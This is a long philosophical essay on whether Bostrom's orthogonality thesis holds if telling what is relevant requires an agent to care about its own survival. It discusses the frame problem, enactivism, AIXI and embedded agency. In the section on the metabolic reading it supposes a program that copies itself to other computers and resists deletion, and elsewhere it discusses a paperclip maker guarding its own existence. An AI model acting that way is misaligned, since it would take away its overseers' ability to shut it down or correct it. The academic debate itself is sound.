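# The orthogonality thesis if relevance requires caring

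## The orthogonality thesis and the problem of relevance

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that one can infer almost nothing about an agent's ultimate goals from its intelligence. A very capable mind could devote itself to curing diseases or to counting grains of sand.

Researchers in cognitive science and the philosophy of biology have separately studied how a mind picks out the few things that matter in a situation from the countless things that don't. Some have concluded that only a being with a stake in its own survival can do this. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis may be false, because intelligence would then come with one particular goal.

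### Bostrom's thesis and the paperclip maker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, an agent could sit at any point. Bostrom adds a looser version, in which "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any" final goal. This wording allows for a few exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

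Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it leaves out wisdom and any sense of which ends are worth having. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. For example, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it, because they do it to stay out of trouble and would stop if they could do so safely.

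Bostrom's best-known example of a strange final goal is maximising the number of paperclips in all the space and time an artificial intelligence could ever affect. An AI with this goal would want steel, electricity and factories, and probably a good grasp of human politics, as means to making paperclips. It would have no further reason for wanting the paperclips themselves. It would also have a reason to stay in existence, but only because it could not make paperclips if it stopped running.

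Bostrom believes this is possible mainly because the search for a good plan can serve any goal. The skill that finds the most efficient way to make a vaccine could also find the most efficient way to make paperclips. He also warns against generalising from people, who are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical. Even an alien would have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind, Bostrom writes, need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree". The work on relevance casts doubt on this last claim.

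### The frame problem

To plan how to make paperclips, or do anything else, an agent has to work out what would follow from its actions. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates how this can fail with a story about three robots. Each robot in turn learns that its spare battery is locked in a room with a time bomb. The first robot, R1, sees that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the same wagon, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb out too.

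The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. So the designers teach their next robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and ignore the latter. R2D1 is sitting outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

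Everything on R2D1's list was irrelevant, but the robot had to look at each fact before marking it so. Because there is no end of such facts, the sorting took as long as the thinking it was supposed to save. Dennett quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky making the same complaint about planning programs built on formal logic, that axioms about relevance do not stop such a program from deriving all the useless conclusions and also add statements that those conclusions are useless. A workable planner would be one that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", in Dennett's phrase, and it would have to ignore the right part.

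The frame problem, in the broad sense that bears on the orthogonality thesis, is the problem of how a limited mind picks out what is relevant to its situation without first checking everything. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrower problem that does not bear on the thesis, which is how to write down in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the narrower problem as "more-or-less solved" and treats the broad one as a separate question.

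Faster computers would not make exhaustive checking possible. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) notes that a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, which he points out is more than the number of particles in the universe, even though chess is a small domain with fixed rules. A 500-word answer composed from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers, and in a room with a bomb, nobody can even list the possible actions.

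Better knowledge would not be enough either. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as the wagon moves, and so on without limit. Although the one number that could save the robot is in its memory, the robot still has to find it in time. Bostrom counts prediction as one of the skills that make up intelligence, but perfect predictions are not enough for planning. Whatever lets a mind go straight to the relevant fact is therefore part of intelligence even in Bostrom's narrow sense, and a defender of the thesis cannot set it aside as an extra human gift.

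### Why sugar is food for a bacterium

People seldom behave like R2D1. A parent running into a burning house does not think about the wallpaper. One explanation is that the child matters to the parent, so the child, the smoke and the stairs stand out before any reasoning begins. The enactive approach is a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as something living bodies do to stay alive. Its supporters argue that things matter in this way even to very simple organisms, and their usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

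*Living Ways of Sense Making* (Thompson, 2012) describes the mechanism, which is simple. Many bacteria swim by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When the filaments turn in coordination, they form a propeller and the cell moves forward; otherwise it tumbles at random. As it swims, the cell senses whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling. It holds its course if the concentration is rising, and if it is falling, it tumbles until it happens on a direction in which the sugar increases again. These two moves can carry it a long way towards better conditions. The cell can detect about fifty chemicals, and nothing else dissolved in the water affects its course, so in a very small way it does what R2D1 could not, which is to ignore irrelevant things without first having to examine them.

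Thompson argues that nothing in the structure of a sugar molecule makes it food. Sugar is food only for something that needs to keep itself going, as a living cell does. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) explain in *The Enactive Approach* that a cell's membrane holds its contents close enough together for chemical reactions to run, and that those reactions produce the material that repairs the membrane. A system that keeps producing and repairing itself in this way is self-maintaining. In living things, biologists call this process autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. If the membrane breaks open, the cell's contents drift apart into the surrounding water. The cell is precarious, meaning that it will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. A stone can break too, but it doesn't have to do anything to persist if nobody disturbs it.

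Once a system is precarious in this way, events can be good or bad for it, and not only by an observer's standard. Concern here means being in that state. A drought may be a disaster for the farmers along a river, but it is not bad for the river, which, in Heylighen's example, takes no steps to refill itself. Self-concern is concern whose object is the system's own continued existence. Thompson takes the word from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who applied it to living things in general. The definition does not require the bacterium to feel anything.

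Self-repair alone does not amount to concern. Chemists have made tiny bubbles that produce and mend their own membranes but cannot steer towards better surroundings. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require the system to register whether its conditions are improving or getting worse, and to adjust itself accordingly.

Does a bacterium's need for food guide its swimming, or is the swimming a reflex that would run the same without the need? Some experiments suggest that the need guides it. Di Paolo and Thompson report that certain species are not attracted to chemicals they cannot digest, even when those chemicals excite the same sensors as a food. When experimenters block the digestion of one food, the cells stop swimming towards it but still swim towards others. Other bacteria fit this account less well. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims towards some compounds that it never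 takes in.

A larger doubt is how much such a simple creature can show. Dennett remarks that insects seem to run on ready-made routines, which solve in advance the problems they are likely to meet but fail badly in unusual conditions. The same is presumably true of the bacterium. Natural selection settled long ago which fifty chemicals it would respond to, so the cell never has to work out what is relevant in a situation its ancestors did not face. The example shows clearly what it is for something to matter to a system, but it is much weaker evidence that mattering solves the frame problem for a mind in an open-ended world.

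### How the two ideas collide

Several writers still make the stronger claim. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) write in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that a creature cannot tell what is relevant to it if nothing in its world is good or bad, and that genuine motivation can arise only from precariousness. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) write in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that anything resembles anything else in countless ways, and that an agent's goals and needs pick out the resemblances that count. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. The general form of the idea, the concern claim, is that telling what is relevant in open-ended situations requires concern.

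The concern claim conflicts with Bostrom's thesis. Intelligence requires a grasp of relevance, which requires concern, and concern is first of all for oneself. It seems to follow that intelligence comes with a goal already in it, and that a machine that cared only about paperclips could never become clever enough to be dangerous. Heylighen comes close to this conclusion when he argues that any intelligence separated from values would run into the frame problem.

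The argument depends mostly on its last step. If relevance required only a goal of some kind, Bostrom's thesis would face no problem, since the paperclip maker has a goal that makes steel relevant and the colour of the factory walls irrelevant. The difficulty arises if the goal that makes things relevant has to be the agent's own survival. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon explains that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell think the problem given to a machine determines what is relevant, whereas enactivists think the kind of being that faces the problem determines it.

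Dennett's story poses a difficulty for any quick argument from survival to relevance. R1's only task was to fend for itself, and it went into the room to fetch its own power supply, yet it still wheeled out the bomb. Making survival a machine's top goal evidently does not give it a sense of what matters, so defenders of the concern claim must mean something deeper by concern than having such a goal.

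Whether they are right is disputed. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) raises the objection that intelligence need not depend on having a living body just because every intelligent agent so far has had one. Staying alive may just be a task hard enough to require intelligence. Heylighen himself thinks that language models get around the frame problem, even though they have no drive to preserve themselves, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from. Jaeger and colleagues, by contrast, hold that no algorithm can solve the problem of relevance. The question here is what happens to the orthogonality thesis if relevance does require caring, and caring starts with oneself.

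One possible answer is that a capable mind could not have some goals. On this view, it could not be indifferent to its own existence, so a capable machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips would be impossible. A highly intelligent machine whose only goal was to stop existing might be impossible too.

Self-concern may instead leave the choice of other goals as free as before. The machine would then care about continuing to exist and also about paperclips, and its self-concern would not stop anyone from replacing the paperclip goal with one about sand grains or the welfare of children.

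Alternatively, the orthogonality thesis may survive unchanged. Bostrom already expects the paperclip maker to protect its own existence so that it can keep making paperclips. If this instrumental concern is enough to make some facts relevant to the agent and others irrelevant, then the agent has all the self-concern it needs and could still have any final goal the thesis allows.

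## Four readings of the claim that relevance requires concern

The claim that relevance requires concern has at least four readings, which would weaken Bostrom's thesis to very different degrees. The weakest, the standard reading, holds that a system can tell what is relevant only if it has some standard of better and worse. The ownership reading adds that this standard must be the system's own rather than one an observer applies to it. The survival reading adds that the standard must be rooted in the system's continued existence. The strongest, the metabolic reading, also requires that existence to be materially precarious, like that of a living cell.

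Each reading implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones, so each step to a stronger reading needs its own argument. Writers often take several steps at once. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, cover the steps from having goals to being mortal in a single paragraph.

### Some standard of better and worse

In the 2006 Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, the philosopher John Haugeland explains the problem of relevance with a sentence that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960: "The box was in the pen." A translation program has to decide whether "pen" means a fountain pen or a child's playpen, because most other languages don't use one word for both. A person knows at once that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of boxes and pens along with thousands of other facts, but it would still have to work out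 that size is the relevant fact. If the previous sentence were about a missing microfilm, the box might be tiny and "pen" could mean a fountain pen.

Size is relevant here because the translator is trying to get the meaning right. Someone carrying the box upstairs needs to know its weight, and a customs officer wants to know what is in it. Without any aim, no fact about the box would be more relevant than any other. This is a strong argument for the standard reading.

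In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue that explaining how minds pick out what is relevant is a problem throughout cognitive science. They call this ability relevance realization. In their view, no general theory can specify which things are relevant, because relevant things have no property in common. They compare relevance to fitness in biology. Thick fur makes an animal fit in the Arctic but unfit in a desert, so biologists explain the process by which natural selection produces fit animals instead of listing fit traits, and a theory of relevance should likewise describe a process.

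Vervaeke and colleagues propose a process called opponent processing, in which a mind plays competing strategies against each other and keeps adjusting the balance. A bird at a berry bush can keep eating or fly off to look for a better bush. It can also concentrate on the berries or keep glancing up for hawks. No fixed balance would suit every situation, so the bird has to keep shifting it, partly according to its own state, such as how full it is. In episode 31 of his lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke describes the standards for this process as logistical rather than logical. The two most important are efficiency and resiliency, which trade off against each other. A bird that never looked up would eat more berries per minute but would be more likely to be caught by a hawk.

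Bostrom's paperclip maker meets this requirement, since its goal supplies the standard. It would also face the bird's choice, between improving the factory it has and looking for a better design. Opponent processing would help it use its resources well, whatever its goal. The standard reading is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis. It rules out an intelligent mind with no goals, but the thesis is about which goals an intelligent mind could have.

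### A standard of the system's own

One reason to ask for more is that an observer can find a standard of better and worse almost anywhere. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. One could say that a thermostat prefers 20 degrees, although the preference belongs to whoever set the dial. If such a description were enough for having goals, a hurricane would have them too. López-Díaz and Gershenson think a cell is different because its parts help to maintain the organisation that allows them to keep working.

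Jaeger and colleagues, now including Vervaeke, make a related criticism of the 2012 theory. A mind must already have goals to divide its resources among them, and the theory took those goals for granted. This may be acceptable for people, who obviously have intentions, but it doesn't explain where a simpler creature's goals come from.

Their case against algorithms starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world, because the rules list every piece and every legal move in advance. In a large world, nobody can list everything that might matter. Rules of thumb save a great deal of searching, but to choose one, an agent must first recognise what kind of situation it is in, and that already requires some sense of what is relevant. A procedure for choosing the rule would have the same difficulty, and so on without end. In their view,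 an algorithm never faces this difficulty because a programmer has already framed its world.

This regress is a good reason to think that something other than step-by-step inference has to frame a problem first, but not yet a reason to think that concern has to do it. Natural selection framed the bacterium's problem, and training might frame a machine's. Jaeger and colleagues reply that an algorithm can only mimic relevance realization and will always miss part of a large world. They may be right about what it misses. But a mimic that could pick out the relevant facts well enough to make excellent plans would be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, since he defines intelligence by skill and not by how the skill arose.

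Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, states the ownership requirement most bluntly. He argues that organisms set their own goals, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from someone outside it. This includes large language models, because people built them to complete text. For Jaeger, this difference is enough to show that algorithms are tools and never agents.

It isn't obvious what makes a goal a system's own. It might be enough that the goal guides the system and would continue to do so with no observers. The paperclip maker passes that test, since it would keep making paperclips with no humans left. But a thermostat in an empty house also passes, so defenders of the ownership reading need a stricter test. Jaeger requires that the system produced the goal itself, which would rule out a paperclip maker whose programmers typed in its goal.

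Even so, the ownership reading would rule out one way of making a paperclip maker without ruling out any final goal. An agent that came to value paperclips on its own would satisfy Jaeger's requirement, and its final goal would be just as strange as the one Bostrom imagined. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, however they arise.

A critic can also reject the rule about origins. Nobody chooses to like sweet things or to love their children. People got these goals from evolution and upbringing, but the goals are still their own. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who are sympathetic to the idea of inner purpose, warn that it is not enough by itself to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

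### A standard rooted in continued existence

The survival reading tries to explain how a system could have a standard of its own that no designer or earlier goal supplied. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, find the source in self-production. They follow Hans Jonas, who held that an organism exists only because of what it does. Its activity therefore has a direction before anyone gives it a goal, and Weber and Varela conclude that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". Things outside a cell enter its "sphere of relevance" only by helping or threatening this activity, as something to approach or to escape. Jaeger similarly writes that the first goal of any organism is to go on existing and that nobody told it to.

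Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. Life is autopoiesis, or self-production.
2. Autopoiesis gives rise to a self, an individual distinct from its surroundings.
3. A self brings with it a world, which consists of the things it can interact with.
4. The emergence of a self and its world is sense-making, in which the surroundings take on value for the organism.
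5. Sense-making is cognition, in the minimal sense of sensing and moving in ways that keep the organism going.

These steps lead from life to cognition. If they are sound, every living thing has some sense of what is relevant. The concern claim needs the reverse, that everything with a sense of what is relevant has a stake in its own survival. Thompson presents the last two steps as equations, so one can read them backwards, from cognition to a self with a world. But he says only that autopoiesis *entails* a self, so something else could also produce one. The argument therefore supports at most the ownership reading when read backwards. Weber and Varela allow for other kinds of self. They say that a multicellular animal is not autopoietic in the way a single cell is, and that how it makes sense of the world depends on its nervous system.

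The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected that calling all life cognitive confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson answers that adaptation is only the background condition of being alive. Any organism that has not fallen apart is adapted, and cognition is the activity that keeps it from falling apart. This usage is consistent, but it makes cognition a very modest achievement. Bostrom is concerned with prediction and planning, and one could agree that yeast is cognitive in Thompson's sense without knowing whether a planner has to be alive.

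Critics also question whether a cell has any purposes. Weber and Varela rely on Jonas's view that only a living being can recognise life. On this view, people know from their own case what it is to strive to go on existing, so they can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, call this an anthropomorphic inference. They argue that anyone who wants their account to fit current science must either avoid the inference or explain why it is harmless. Varela himself, in his early work with the biologist Humberto Maturana, had held that living systems have purposes only in an observer's description. If that earlier view is right, a bacterium finds its food without having any standard of its own.

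### Why staying alive does not make some things matter more

If any organism that has not fallen apart is adapted, as Thompson replies to Boden, then a starving cell is as well adapted as a well-fed one until it dies. Di Paolo (2005) argues in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that self-production alone can provide only an all-or-nothing norm of this kind. Suppose a cell dies when its energy falls below 10 units. It is alive at both 11 and 90 units, and nothing in the idea of self-production makes 11 worse. But relevance comes in degrees. A smell of smoke matters more than a dripping tap, and a bacterium responds to falling sugar levels long before it is close to death.

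Di Paolo's solution is adaptivity, the self-adjustment that he and Thompson also require for concern. When an adaptive system comes close enough to the limit at which it would cease to exist, it can tell whether a change is carrying it towards or away from that limit, and it acts to slow or reverse the dangerous changes. An adaptive cell can treat 11 units and falling differently from 11 units and rising. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the cell but still part of the same living whole. They add that behaviour can grow more complex without limit only once there is a nervous system.

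Adaptivity makes the survival reading much more believable, because it explains how a need to survive could produce a graded scale of importance. But it also gives the other side an argument. The sorting now depends on a regulator that tracks how far a quantity is from a limit and which way it is moving, and this would work for quantities that have nothing to do with survival. A paperclip maker could track how far its output was above some minimum, and treat a strike at the steelworks as more urgent the closer output came to that minimum. Defenders of the survival reading would answer that nobody chose the limit at which a cell dies, and that a paperclip maker, unlike the cell, would still exist after crossing its limit. This is a good reason to say that the cell's standard is more truly its own, but it doesn't suggest that the paperclip maker would be worse at noticing strikes.

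### Where the pressure on final goals begins

If the survival reading is nevertheless correct, then unlike the earlier readings, it limits what an intelligent agent's final goals can be. Imagine that Bostrom's paperclip maker has turned everything else within its reach into paperclips and could make a few thousand more by dismantling itself. It would do so, because it valued its existence only as a means to making paperclips. An agent whose sense of better and worse was based on its own continued existence would have some reason to refuse. On the survival reading, an agent that valued only paperclips for their own sake would lack the kind of standard that relevance requires, so it could not be highly intelligent.

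How many goals this rules out depends on what "rooted" means. On a strict reading, things can matter to a system only because they affect its survival. Weber and Varela's account of how things enter the sphere of relevance suggests this reading. Survival would then be the only possible final goal, and paperclips, friendship and mathematics could matter only as means to it.

That is hard to believe of human beings. Jaeger admits in a footnote that there are exceptions to the rule that organisms try above all to stay alive. He explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. He does not think this explains suicide, though he notes that overcoming the instinct to survive takes considerable effort. A person who plans such an act can still tell which facts are relevant to it.

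On a looser reading, a mind might need to care about itself to begin telling important things from unimportant ones, but might later come to care about other things for their own sake, perhaps through habit or social life. Paperclips could then be a final goal again, alongside survival and possibly, eventually, instead of it. This reading would rule out only agents that became intelligent without ever having cared about themselves.

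### Caring about a way of life

It is also unclear what has to continue to exist. Weber and Varela quote Jonas's remark that the question is not duration as such but "duration of what?" For Haugeland, metabolism is not what matters. In a 1979 essay on understanding natural language, he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin 2025) interprets the remark through Haugeland's later work on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger called the kind of being that people have *Dasein*, and in *Dasein Disclosed* Haugeland takes the word to mean primarily a way of living rather than an individual.

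In the Eurozine interview, Haugeland's example is science. Scientists commit themselves to theories that rule out certain results, and then run experiments that might produce those results. He says that people who didn't give a damn about a conflict between theory and result could not be scientists. Scientists usually resolve the conflict with more work. Occasionally they can't, and then they have to face the possibility of giving the whole thing up, as physicists did with parts of Newton's mechanics. They risk losing a way of doing science and their idea of who they are, though not necessarily their lives.

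Haugeland was confident that computers could not take responsibility in this way. Unlike a person, who can refuse to follow a rule, a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority.

Lemelin accepts that language models now meet the kind of challenge that defeated the programs Haugeland was writing about in 1979, but holds that Haugeland's point applies even more strongly to them because they still don't understand what they write. This defence narrows the claim that relevance requires concern. If a system that doesn't care about anything can work out which sort of pen the box was in, then caring is necessary for understanding in some richer sense, but not for the skill of finding what is relevant, which is the skill Bostrom's thesis is about.

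Haugeland's kind of caring also places few limits on what one can care about. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) builds on Haugeland and describes caring as morally neutral. Drug cartels care about their operations and orient themselves in the world through them, just as Médecins Sans Frontières does. Making paperclips could seemingly be a way of life in this sense too. A machine that had staked everything on it would be concerned for its own future as a paperclip maker and would still have the final goal Bostrom gave it.

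By contrast, Rousse's July 2026 essay *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* describes the paperclip maker as intelligent but indifferent to what it is doing, because it cannot ask which ends are worth pursuing. Yet the essay ends with a defence of punk rock. Rousse, who plays in punk bands, writes that punks do what they do because they love it, and that a meaningful life needs some activities of this kind. If asked why they do what they do, both the punks and the paperclip maker would soon run out of reasons. But the punks, unlike the machine, can come to wonder whether what they do is still worth it.

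If intelligence needed that ability, there would be a limit to how rigidly a capable agent could hold its final goal. This limit would not determine which goal the agent started with, or guarantee that the agent would ever change its mind. Haugeland's own requirement is even weaker. He says that the readiness to give up a whole practice is necessary at least sometimes and in some people. A paperclip maker that abandoned its theories of metallurgy when experiments contradicted them would already have the everyday kind of responsibility that he thinks drives most research.

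### An existence that takes constant work

On the metabolic reading, relevance requires a body that has to work to stay in existence, so a way of life is not enough. Weber and Varela stress that an organism keeps its identity only by constantly exchanging its matter. The atoms in a cell come and go while the cell remains, and the cell would die if the exchange stopped. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom" because the organism is not tied to any particular matter but always needs more. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the same condition in terms of time. The structures that hold a living system together act, decay and grow again, some quickly and others slowly, and the system lasts only as long as renewal keeps up with decay.

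A program could satisfy the survival reading without being alive in this way. A program whose final goal is to keep itself running might copy itself to other computers and resist every attempt to delete it. But if someone cuts the power, the file stays on the disk, and the program can restart unchanged a year later. Jaeger and colleagues would consider its motivation an imitation, because the program is not precarious in the way a living thing is.

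The argument has some intuitive force, because it is hard to see why anything should be urgent for a being with nothing to lose. But this shows only that failure must be possible. A robot with a flat battery at the bottom of a mine has failed, and so has a program after someone destroys its last copy. Further argument is needed to show that the failure must be the kind that threatens a cell. Jaeger and colleagues add that without a drive to go on living there would be no open-ended evolution, the process that keeps producing new forms of life. Mortality may well have been necessary for intelligence to evolve, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent system has to be mortal, any more than a calculator has to be mortal because mortal people invented arithmetic. Rousse asks whether something without a vulnerable and finite body could care, and leaves the question open.

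The metabolic reading mainly restricts the hardware on which the paperclip maker could run. It could not be intelligent on an ordinary computer, but neither could a machine devoted to curing diseases or to its own survival. Jaeger accepts this consequence and predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, it will come from a biological laboratory. Such a laboratory might grow a creature that repaired its own tissues and wanted to make paperclips. The creature would have to spend some of its time finding energy and repairing itself, but so would Bostrom's machine. Whether it could want paperclips for their own sake would still depend on how strictly its other concerns had to be rooted in its survival.

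## What would count as a restriction on the orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, for nearly every final goal *g* and nearly every level of intelligence *i*, some possible agent has both. The thesis allows a few exceptions, so to refute it a critic has to find more than a handful of pairs that no possible agent could have. It isn't enough that nobody has built a brilliant machine with a certain goal, or that building one would be hard. Bostrom says in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that giving a very intelligent agent the goal one wants may be difficult in practice.

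Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, makes the claim easier to test by focusing on whether highly intelligent agents could have nearly any goal. Lower levels of intelligence pose little problem, because one can always make an agent stupider.

### Four claims with the same name

Bostrom and Armstrong both defend only the claim that a suitable agent could exist somewhere. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, point out that this claim doesn't specify the agent's environment. They accept a "weak" thesis, that nearly every pair of intelligence level and goal is possible in some environment, but argue against a "strong" one, that nearly every pair is possible in any environment. By writing "in principle", Bostrom seems to commit himself only to the weak thesis.

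*Orthogonality Thesis*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also has a weak and a strong form, but its strong form is about difficulty. Suppose aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. The strong form says that an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be at least as good at making them as those people, without needing extra complexity or a blind spot. The claim would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because of a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they were and also made it a worse planner.

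According to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has some doubts about this version. Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain achievable goals would remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, though he doesn't think this is the most likely outcome. Bostrom expects simple goals, such as counting sand, to be easier to build into an AI than anything resembling human values.

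The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination can still be rare, as two-metre jockeys are. Some readers instead take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", as if learning that an agent is intelligent told you nothing about its likely goals. Armstrong encourages this reading by opening with a list of famous scientists, from the left-wing Oppenheimer to the right-wing von Neumann and from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, to suggest that high intelligence has little effect on people's ethics. Bostrom thinks one could often predict a machine's goals from what its designers wanted, or from the person whose brain it copies.

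### When an exception becomes a refutation

Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or enough processing power to connect the goal to its decisions. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom calls these constraints weak, but Lincoln Cannon thinks at least two of them are strong in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012).

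Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, as with the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He still allows impossible goals. An agent trying to disprove a basic rule of logic, for example, would soon be looking for a contradiction in logic as a whole, which mathematicians have occasionally done.

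We can see the problem in each of these exceptions from the goal itself. For example, it takes no theory of the mind to see that wanting to be stupid is bad for an agent's intelligence. A restriction on goals hostile to self-maintenance would rest on a disputed theory of how minds find what is relevant. It might also be a bigger problem for Bostrom, depending on what "hostile" means.

If the ban covers only the goal of ceasing to exist, it looks much like Bostrom's own example, since a mind that urgently wants to be dead won't stay intelligent for long either. The survival reading is stricter, because it implies that a mind that wanted only to end could never have become highly intelligent, whereas Bostrom's example allows the mind to be highly intelligent until it gets its wish. Even so, this rules out very few goals, and the thesis can allow it as one more exception.

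The ban might instead cover every goal that an agent would give up its existence to serve. The paperclip maker, which would dismantle itself to make a few more paperclips, would then be impossible. So would a machine that cared only about curing malaria, because it would give up its last working part if the cure required it. The ban would cover nearly every goal that doesn't include survival. If it held, Bostrom would be wrong to claim that designers could build agents that place no final value on their own survival.

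To decide whether a ban on certain final goals is an exception to the orthogonality thesis or a refutation of it, one can ask how much the ban would let one infer about an agent's final goals from its intelligence alone. The narrow ban would let one infer only that the agent doesn't have its own destruction as a final goal, while the broad ban would let one infer that it values its survival for its own sake. Counting goals can't settle the question, because for every goal that leaves survival out, such as making paperclips, there is another that adds it, such as making paperclips and staying in existence. Even the broad ban would therefore leave at least as many goals as it removed.

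### An ideal agent that accepts any goal

Armstrong's main argument for bare possibility starts from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) describes AIXI as acting in rounds. In each round, it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by some final round.

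AIXI doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which means that a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops every program that conflicts with what has happened so far. It then follows the plan π with the highest value of

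Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> × R(q, π),

where q stands for each remaining program and R(q, π) is the total reward that the plan would earn if q were the real world.

This procedure works the same way whatever the reward is for. Armstrong argues that one can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, for example by connecting AIXI to a device that counts paperclips. He concludes that the thesis seems true "in the extreme theoretical case".

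The same formula works for an agent that seeks its own death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point at which the agent stops receiving observations and rewards, so death is worth exactly zero. The paper considers a relative of AIXI that already knows how its world works. If its rewards are never negative, this agent avoids certain death whenever another option is worth more than zero. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, a fairly good day that was worth 0.8 is worth −0.2, while death is still worth zero, so the agent chooses death as soon as it can. It still predicts and plans exactly as well as before, so even the narrow ban fails for ideal agents.

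AIXI does not quite show that *any* goal is possible. Yudkowsky notes that a computable version can care only about its own sense data, such as a reward signal, and that making it care about creating diamonds in the outside world would be hard. An AIXI connected to a paperclip counter would be just as successful by its own standard if the counter jammed on a high number. Armstrong mentions in a footnote that measuring a goal raises problems about how symbols get their meaning, and sets them aside.

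### Why AIXI never faces the frame problem

Supporters of the claim that relevance requires concern also object, more basically, that AIXI never has to work out what is relevant. Someone else has drawn up its list of possible actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, assume that both this list and the list of things AIXI can perceive are finite. AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so it can check every irrelevant fact and still act on time, whereas Dennett's robot R2D1 ran out of time sorting through them. Jaeger likewise concludes that algorithms in general have "no frame problem to be solved".

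Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to describe the gap between AIXI and real agents, though they are not arguing for the concern claim. Alexei is playing a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind and affects only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and because she is smaller than it, she can't hold an accurate model of it in her head. AIXI is like Alexei. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) add in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. AIXI can stop receiving observations, but it can't be injured or wear out, so it doesn't need the upkeep that makes a cell precarious.

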